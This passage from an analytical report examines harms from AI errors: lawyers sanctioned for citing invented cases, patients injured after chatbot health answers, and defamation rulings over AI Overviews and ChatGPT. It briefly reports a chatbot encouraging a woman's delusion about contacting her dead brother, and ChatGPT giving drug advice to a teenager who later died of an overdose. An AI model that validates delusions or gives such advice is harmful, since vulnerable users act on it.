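Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examines which lawyers get caught submitting AI errors, using 114 US cases decided between June 2023 and October 2025 that involved 129 law firms and government offices. Half were lawyers practicing alone, and another 40 percent were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. The errors came from the plaintiff's side in 56 percent of cases and the defendant's in 31 percent. The AI tool was identified in only 34 cases, 18 of which involved ChatGPT.

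Small practices dominate the US legal profession, as Pfefferkorn points out, so they would make up much of the list even if every lawyer were equally likely to make this mistake. These figures therefore don't show that lawyers in small firms are more careless. To compare the risk, she would have needed to know how many briefs each kind of firm files and how many of those involve AI. Small firms may well have a higher rate, since they have fewer people to check a brief and less money for research services; Schwartz's firm, for example, had no Westlaw or LexisNexis account.

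The figures for AI tools have the same problem. ChatGPT may appear most often because most people use it. Vaquill's count of the newer data found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 cases involving lawyers. Lawyers also sometimes trace an invented case to a source other than a chatbot. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a lawyer had taken one from a Bloomberg Law report, and the court declined to punish an innocent mistake.

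### Who pays

Castel wrote that when a lawyer cites invented cases, the other side spends time and money exposing them, the court has less time for other work, and the client may lose the chance to make an argument based on real law. The $5,000 penalty doesn't measure these losses. It went to the court, and Avianca didn't ask for its legal costs.

Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 US cases in the database that involved lawyers, with a median of $3,000. The figures include both penalties and payments for the other side's costs. The largest, $110,204.38, came from *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* in Oregon, where the court described an attempted correction as a coverup. Someone had deleted the fake cases from the filing but kept the legal claims they were supposed to support.

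An Arizona appeals court came closer to measuring a loss. It ordered a man who had represented himself to pay the legal fees his opponent incurred in dealing with his fake citations, according to Kiowa County Press' *Arizona Court of Appeals*. The court chose this limited sanction because he had no legal training and said he hadn't meant to deceive anyone. He also lost his appeal, but he might have lost it even with real citations.

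Many people who cite invented cases receive only a warning. In a January 2026 copy of Charlotin's database, 28 of the 50 latest decisions involve people representing themselves, and 16 of those 28 ended in a warning. Only five of the 50 list a fine or an order to pay costs. These outcomes may understate the harm to the person, who may have no argument left once the court disregards the invented cases.

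A lawyer's mistake can also hurt a client who had no part in it. In New Mexico, Stephen Aarons used ChatGPT to prepare an appeal for a man convicted of murder. The brief included testimony from four witnesses who didn't exist, two of them police officers. It also attributed false testimony to real people, including a claim that Aarons's client had threatened one of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026). Aarons admitted that he hadn't checked the brief or told his client about the errors.

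The state's Supreme Court held Aarons in contempt, fined him $5,000 and referred him for possible discipline. It found that he showed a lack of concern for his client. He told Reuters that it was "an honest mistake" (Scarcella, 2026, *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*). The fine is a poor measure of the harm to the defendant, who may have lost time or a fair hearing of his appeal. It is unclear whether the errors affected his chances, because an accurate brief might have failed too.

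Amir (2026) reports in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* that a judge removed the lawyers in a Mississippi dispute after both sides cited invented cases. Removing them protects the court, but clients on both sides then need new lawyers. The case also reveals a weakness in relying on opposing lawyers to catch false citations, as happened in *Mata*, where Avianca's lawyers gave the first warning. A lawyer who trusts AI for their own brief may be less likely to look up the other side's cases.

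A lawyer who buys a specialist tool is still responsible for errors. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel. The Sixth Circuit appeals court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". Accuracy tests of such products are consistent with this warning.

A lawyer may pick up an invented citation from a search engine's AI answer without setting out to use a chatbot. In November 2026, two High Court judges in England criticized a senior prosecutor, Ravinder Dhillon, for citing a case that didn't exist. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes an extract saying that the Guardian understood the citation came from an AI response to an internet search.

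### Invented cases in court orders

An invented case does more damage in a judge's order than in a brief, because the order binds the parties. In June 2025, a Georgia appeals court canceled a trial judge's order that had relied on cases apparently invented by AI. The trial judge's order seems to be the first known ruling in which a judge sided with someone who relied on such citations, according to *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* (Belanger, 2025).

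The losing side had to appeal to get the error corrected. Someone who can't afford an appeal, or doesn't know that the cases are fake, remains bound by the order. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* reports that other judges and their clerks have also been responsible for AI errors. Nobody knows how many orders contain an invented case that neither side noticed.

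An order that exposes a fake case can also spread it. Castel attached a copy of *Varghese* to his decision as a warning. Westlaw and Lexis imported the text with working links to its citations, some of which led to other fake cases, according to UNC Law Library. Within days, both companies had replaced the text with an image and added disclaimers. By June 2026, only one other court had cited *Varghese*, in a decision about the danger of invented cases.

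### What the counts leave out

The database can't give an error rate because nobody knows how many court filings people write with AI. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, from Clio, which sells software to law firms, compared the 955 US cases then in the database with about 40 million US court cases filed since January 2023. That is roughly one documented hallucination for every 41,000 cases.

The figure is reassuring only if people used AI in most of the 40 million cases and courts caught most of the errors. Suppose people used AI to help write filings in one case in ten, and one hallucination in 100 led to a decision in the database. The rate would then be about one in 41 cases with AI-assisted filings, a thousand times Clio's figure. Both assumptions are invented, but no available data rule them out. Many court cases also end without anyone filing a legal argument that could contain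 an AI error.

AI use in court filings is hard to measure. Researchers at Stanford studied complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, in four US state courts. They estimated how many resembled filings in Charlotin's database, which they used as examples of AI writing, more than filings from before ChatGPT. In Santa Clara County, California, the share rose from almost zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*. But one AI detector flagged between 10 and 98 percent of the same complaints, depending on its settings.

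AI use is growing among lawyers too. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports a summer 2026 survey in which 96 percent of law students working as summer associates used AI on the job, up from 80 percent a year earlier. If more people use AI while the number of invented cases stays the same, the risk per filing is falling. Courts and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for fake citations, which would raise the count even if nobody made more errors. Because both use and detection have changed, the totals can't establish whether a typical AI-assisted brief is now safer.

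Uncaught errors are missing from the records, and some courts probably report more of the errors they catch than others do. In June 2026, about 720 of the US cases came from federal courts and 340 from state courts, even though state courts handle far more lawsuits. Federal decisions are easier to find online. In the UK, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached only 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October 2026. Differences in what courts publish may explain part of the gap between the two countries.

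Charlotin doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered, and he is right about the documented ones. But the documented cases can't show that the problem is small, because invented citations that nobody detects never enter the database.

### Carelessness or harm from AI

Many lawyers blame the people who file these documents. Above the Law, a legal news site, accepts that AI tools make errors but argues that fake cases reach court because lawyers fail to check them. Clio compares AI to a typist or a junior colleague, whose work a lawyer already has a duty to review.

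Schwartz couldn't find *Varghese* but cited it anyway, and LoDuca didn't read any of the cases. When Aarons took on the murder appeal in 2025, there had been about two years of warnings about invented citations. *New Mexico Supreme Court finds attorney in contempt of court* (Olaque, 2026) reports that he told the court he had assumed ChatGPT would produce a "bulletproof summary". One of the justices asked him whether he ever followed the news.

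Pfefferkorn agrees that lawyers are responsible for what they sign, but also blames the companies. In many of her cases, the lawyer hadn't understood that AI tools can produce false information. She argues that companies shouldn't let their marketing obscure their disclaimers, especially when they sell a tool for legal research. Lawyers in small firms are also short of time and staff, so a tool that promises to save both is hard to resist.

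The lawyer's carelessness and ChatGPT's false answer were both necessary for the harm, so AI contributed to it even if the lawyer was to blame. An overworked lawyer using an ordinary database might have missed a useful case or misread a real one, but would have been very unlikely to file six decisions that didn't exist. Judge Castel, after years on the bench, called the situation unprecedented.

The argument about carelessness is also much weaker for people who represent themselves, and they are the majority. They have no professional training, may not know that a free database exists, and often use AI because they can't afford a lawyer. But without AI, some of them would have filed something worse or nothing at all. The database has no entries for people AI helped to make a sound argument, so it can't show whether AI leaves people who represent themselves better or worse off overall.

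The lawyers' carelessness in these cases is a reason to doubt that patients will verify what they read. Lawyers have a duty to check citations and can look one up in a minute, yet many don't. Someone asking about a rash has no such duty and usually no equally quick way to check.

### What courts have tried

Courts have mostly applied existing rules, which require lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before filing. Judges have fined lawyers, referred them for discipline, struck out briefs and ordered training. One Florida lawyer had to speak to bar associations or law students about the experience. In Vaquill's count, 116 of the 587 US cases involving lawyers, or 20 percent, led to a professional sanction.

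Judges also tend to reward honesty. *You won't believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted* (Belanger, 2025) describes a review of 23 cases in which lawyers were punished. Many of the judges noted that the simplest way to avoid or reduce a penalty was to promptly admit using AI. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. A Colorado lawyer who falsely blamed an intern was suspended for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days. Rewarding honesty encourages people to correct errors before a judge relies on them, but it does little to prevent the errors.

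The American Bar Association, the main national organization for US lawyers, issued an opinion on the use of AI in July 2024. The opinion requires law firm managers to set clear policies and lets the amount of checking depend on the tool and the task. Court rules vary. In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filings to include verification that the cited authorities exist and the citations are accurate. The Fifth Circuit considered but rejected a certification rule for all lawyers. The Ninth Circuit imposed a certification rule on a single firm for two years and suspended two of its lawyers from practicing before the court for six months. New Mexico has a committee of judges, academics and state lawmakers that will make yearly recommendations, according to KANW (2026).

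There is little evidence so far that any of this works. Recorded cases involving lawyers rose steeply after both the publicity over *Mata* and the bar association's opinion, though they might have risen faster without either. The apparent decline in 2026 began before Florida changed its rules, and one state's rule couldn't explain a worldwide trend. Better AI tools are at least as plausible a cause of the decline.

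A fairer test would compare courts that adopt a verification rule with similar courts that don't. Someone would also need to check a random sample of filings from both, because a rule could make clerks more watchful, so that they catch more errors even if filings contain fewer. Free software from the nonprofit Free Law Project could help by checking citations against real court records, though it wouldn't catch real cases cited for false claims.

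## Injured and defamed people: case reports and lawsuits

A 60-year-old man with no history of mental illness went to an emergency department because he believed his neighbor was poisoning him. For three months, after consulting ChatGPT, he had been using sodium bromide instead of table salt. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger and colleagues, 2025), written by his physicians, is among the most detailed published reports of an injury linked to a chatbot's health advice.

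### Bromide in place of salt

The man had read about the harm done by table salt (sodium chloride) and was surprised to find advice only about cutting down on sodium. He had studied nutrition in college, so he decided to experiment on himself by cutting out chloride instead. He told his doctors he had read in ChatGPT that bromide could replace chloride, and he bought sodium bromide online.

Too much bromide causes bromism, a poisoning that can affect the mind, the nerves and the skin. It was once common because many over-the-counter medicines contained bromide, and it may have contributed to up to 8 percent of psychiatric admissions in the early twentieth century. US regulators ended these uses between 1975 and 1989, and cases became rare.

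The first blood test wrongly showed too much chloride, which the man had been avoiding, because the usual laboratory test can register bromide as chloride. A separate test later measured his bromide at 1,700 milligrams per liter, more than 230 times the upper reference limit of 7.3. Within a day of admission he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily. He stayed for three weeks and took an antipsychotic drug. Two weeks after leaving, he was stable without it.

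The blood test leaves little doubt about the poisoning, but it is much less certain what ChatGPT told him. Eichenberger and colleagues didn't have the conversation and could only infer from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 themselves what chloride can be replaced with, the reply included bromide. It also included a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

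The test by Eichenberger and colleagues shows that ChatGPT could have suggested bromide, but whether the suggestion was false depends on the man's question. If he asked what he could eat instead of chloride, an answer that named bromide without a warning was false and dangerous. If he asked a general chemistry question, the answer may have been true. Eichenberger and colleagues think the answer probably referred to another use, such as cleaning. In that case the man mistakenly applied it to food, though ChatGPT might have prevented this by asking about his purpose.

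Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that OpenAI pointed to its terms when asked about the case. Under those terms, users should not rely on its output as a sole source, and its services are not for diagnosing or treating illness.

### Other reported injuries

Delayed care is probably a more common harm than poisoning, but it is harder to prove. In "Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT" (2024), Jonathan Saenger and colleagues describe a 63-year-old man who developed double vision after a heart procedure. ChatGPT's explanation reassured him, and he waited about a day before getting help. Doctors diagnosed a transient ischemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply that often comes before a stroke. The delay put him in danger, but he might also have waited if a website had given him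 the same reassurance.

The press has reported worse outcomes, but with less medical detail. In 2025, a man in Ireland told newspapers that ChatGPT had called cancer unlikely when he asked about his sore throat and trouble swallowing. He turned out to have advanced cancer of the esophagus. He believes the chatbot delayed his diagnosis, but nobody has established whether the cancer was still curable when he first asked.

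In January 2026, the news site SFGate reported on a 19-year-old Californian who died of an overdose after asking ChatGPT about drugs for many months. The reporters saw his conversations, in which ChatGPT at first refused to help but later gave advice on taking drugs. The answers are therefore better documented than in the bromide case, but it is harder to tell how much they contributed to his death, because he might have taken the same drugs without them.

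A chatbot can also do harm by agreeing with a false belief. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a 26-year-old woman who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her chat logs show that the chatbot encouraged the belief. She had also been sleeping too little and taking a prescribed stimulant, either of which can contribute to psychosis. Encouraging a false belief differs from giving a wrong answer to a factual question, and the two should be counted separately.

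| Case | Evidence of the injury | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Bromide poisoning | Strong: blood test and hospital records | What he asked and what ChatGPT answered |
| Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack | Strong: physicians' report | Whether he would have waited anyway |
| Cancer of the esophagus | Moderate: patient's account to the press | Whether earlier care would have changed the outcome |
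| Fatal overdose | Strong: a death, with press access to the chats | How much the advice changed what he took |
| Psychosis | Strong: physicians' report and chat logs | The part played by lost sleep and the stimulant |

These cases are good evidence that people sometimes act on a chatbot's answer and are seriously harmed, but they can't show how often this happens. At least 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week. If one in a million of them suffered a serious injury each year, there would be about 300 injuries a year. A handful of published cases is compatible with that rate, and with rates many times higher or lower.

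The published cases are also unlikely to be typical. Medical journals tend to publish unusual cases, such as bromism. They would seldom publish an article about a patient who waited a day too long with an ordinary infection, even if such delays harmed far more people. The reports also leave out people who reached hospital in time because of a chatbot's advice, such as the tax professional's mother in Indonesia.

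### A false answer about an airfare

The best-documented case of a false answer causing a loss involves a few hundred dollars. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. He bought his tickets, flew, and applied in time, but Air Canada refused because its policy didn't allow claims after travel.

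Moffatt had a screenshot showing the exact wording of the answer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found that he had relied on the answer and ordered the airline to pay him C$650.88, the difference between the fare he had paid and the bereavement fare, plus interest and fees.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told a customer. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected that idea because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not.

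The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot may not have used a language model, since Moffatt consulted it before ChatGPT's release. The case is better evidence of how people rely on automated answers, and of who may have to pay when those answers are wrong, than of how often language models make mistakes. It is also easier to hold a company responsible for a statement about its own prices than for one about chemistry or a stranger's past.

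### The Munich ruling

A false answer about someone can also harm them if other people believe it, even if they never used the system. In January 2026, when users typed the name of a Munich publisher's online shop into Google, it suggested adding the German word for "scam". Those who accepted the suggestion saw an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and called the publisher's business practices dubious. It then listed subscription traps, repeated bills and frequent name changes, and included advice for victims.

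The overview had mixed up the publisher with other companies. One of its sources was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publisher. The publisher and a related company complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. A similar overview still appeared on 10 February, and two weeks later Google asked for more information.

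On 28 May 2026, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, banned Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It held that the overviews were Google's own statements because they presented information with their own wording and structure and contained claims that none of the linked pages made. Google had also introduced the AI system and was the only party with influence over its algorithms.

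German courts had previously been more lenient with search engines. The Federal Court of Justice had held that a search engine's operator couldn't be expected to check every page it links to, and that people couldn't make sensible use of the internet without search engines. The operator therefore had to act only when someone alerted it to an obvious violation.

The Munich court thought neither reason applied to AI Overviews. Google can compare an overview with the pages behind it without contacting the people who wrote them, and people don't need overviews to search the web. The court also worried that if Google had to correct only obvious errors, victims of other errors would have no remedy. The publishers couldn't sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the false claims.

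Google defended some of the claims as true, citing bad customer reviews. The court found that the customers had complained about service and unfulfilled orders, but not about being tricked into subscriptions. It refused to ban two statements. One was that the publishers worked with a certain debt collector. The court didn't consider this damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publishers hadn't shown that it was false.

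The ruling is narrower than some headlines suggest. It is a preliminary injunction, which orders Google to stop but awards no damages, and German law allows such an order without proof of fault. The judges also left open whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains, because the publishers had already complained. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's commentary, suggests that the duty to check after a complaint could matter more to search companies than the question of whose statement an overview is. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, thinks the court's theory of liability was unusual, though the falsehood was ordinary.

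Google announced in June that it would appeal the German ruling that held it liable, and described the case as being about "specific and narrow errors" (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*). No appeal ruling seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

The judgment is evidence of potential harm rather than a measured loss. The court found that the accusations could seriously damage the publishers' business, which was enough for an injunction. It didn't need to find that any reader had believed the accusations or canceled an order.

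### Two American defamation suits

The AI company won the first prominent case in the United States. In May 2023, Frederick Riehl, the editor of a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit and gave it a link. ChatGPT at first replied that it couldn't open the link, but then produced a summary in which a radio host, Mark Walters, was accused of embezzling money. The real lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters. Riehl was suspicious, soon found that the summary was wrong, and never published it.

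In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on several grounds. It held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the summary as fact. OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong, Riehl knew this from experience, and he had received a reply saying that the chatbot couldn't read the document. Riehl also hadn't believed the claim.

Walters would have lost even without the warnings. The court found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent, since releasing a product that can make mistakes isn't negligent in itself. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. He conceded that he had suffered no loss. The only known reader didn't believe the answer, so the second step in the harm formula didn't occur.

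Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 for $15 million. He alleges that its AI systems falsely said he had a criminal record, had abused women and had once shot a man in the leg, according to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* (2025) reports Google's response that the claims mostly concerned hallucinations in its older chatbot, Bard, and that it had addressed these in 2023. Starbuck had already sued Meta over similar statements. They settled in August 2025, and he went on to advise Meta on bias in AI.

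Google asked the Delaware Superior Court to dismiss Starbuck's suit, arguing that he hadn't identified anyone who saw or believed the statements and hadn't shown actual malice. The court denied the request on 24 July 2026 (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*).

That decision lets Starbuck continue, but it doesn't establish that Google defamed him. At this stage a court assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. *Can AI Libel You?* (Hoover Institution, 2026), a discussion with the law professor Eugene Volokh, describes Delaware's rules on what a complaint must contain as unusually permissive. The Georgia court ruled later in the process, after both sides had gathered evidence. Starbuck may still lose for the same reasons as Walters, unless he can show that someone believed the claims and that Google knew about them and let them continue.

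Section 230 is the US law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. It offers no protection for AI-generated content, because an AI company can't easily argue that someone else wrote the false sentence. The Munich court used similar reasoning under German law.

When Starbuck sued, no US court had awarded damages over a chatbot's defamatory statement, according to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in techyes' *Anti diversity activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google now*. A suit with evidence of lost business would better test whether courts will award them. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025, alleging that customers had canceled contracts after Google's AI falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company. If the company can prove this, it will have shown that people read the false claim and acted on it, which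 was not shown in *Walters*.

### What a reasonable reader takes as fact

All of these disputes depend partly on whether a reasonable person would treat an AI answer as a statement of fact. Courts have disagreed even about the same product. Four days after the Munich ruling, LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court in Berlin, rejected a perfume company's complaint about AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. Both had named cheap imitations of the company's perfumes. The judges thought a normally informed and reasonably attentive user would see the text as a new format for search results, in which Google summarizes other people's pages. They reasoned that the links make this clear, so Google doesn't have to distance itself from the content.

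The two rulings don't strictly contradict each other. The perfume company sued under trademark and competition law, not over false statements about it, so the question was whether Google had used the brand names in its own commercial communication. But the judges disagreed about how people read an overview and how much control Google has over it. The Berlin court held that Google doesn't control the content, which depends on what others have published. Grünecker finds this view closer to how AI search works.

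The argument for the companies is that a statement's meaning depends on its context. Nobody sues a novelist because a character lies, and a reader who knows that a machine often makes mistakes should check its claims before believing them. Google made a version of this argument in a Munich court, saying that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI-generated information blindly.

The Munich court replied that a false statement doesn't become lawful just because readers could disprove it. German courts already apply this rule to front-page headlines, since many people read only the headline. An overview is likewise complete in itself, and nothing in the overviews in this case indicated that they might be unreliable. The court added that overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check all the links.

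After the German ruling, Google told a reporter that the "overwhelming majority" of AI Overviews are accurate and that people can "dig deeper and verify", according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). Both statements can be true, but the first makes Google's argument harder to accept, because the more accurate a system is, the more reasonable it is to believe any one of its answers.

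A false claim can damage someone's reputation even when the reader doubts it. Suppose a landlord is choosing between two equally good applicants, and an AI overview falsely links one of them to fraud. She knows that one AI answer in ten is wrong and may doubt this one, but still choose the other applicant because checking takes time and she loses nothing by not doing it. A general warning that AI can make mistakes wouldn't help the rejected applicant, who may never find out why he didn't get the apartment.

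The Georgia court's view is more convincing on the facts of its own case. Riehl, a journalist, had a particular reason for doubt because ChatGPT had told him it couldn't open the document. That warning was much more informative than a notice attached to every answer, and experiments on hedging also suggest that people respond better to doubts about a particular answer. It doesn't follow that an ordinary person who searches for a company's name and has nothing to compare the answer with would or should be equally skeptical. Moffatt wasn't skeptical, and the tribunal thought he had behaved reasonably.

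Grünecker warns that making companies liable for every false sentence could lead them to block lawful and useful answers. A company that runs a chatbot can't check each reply before a user sees it. Google told the Munich court that liability would make AI search impossible, but offered no evidence. A duty to check after a complaint would be much less burdensome. In the Munich case, someone at Google would have had to read the overview, open the law firm's article and notice that it was about another company.

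Such a duty works better for defamation than for health. A company that finds a false accusation about itself can complain before more people read it. The man who ate bromide did not know the advice was wrong until he was in hospital, when it was too late for a correction to help him.
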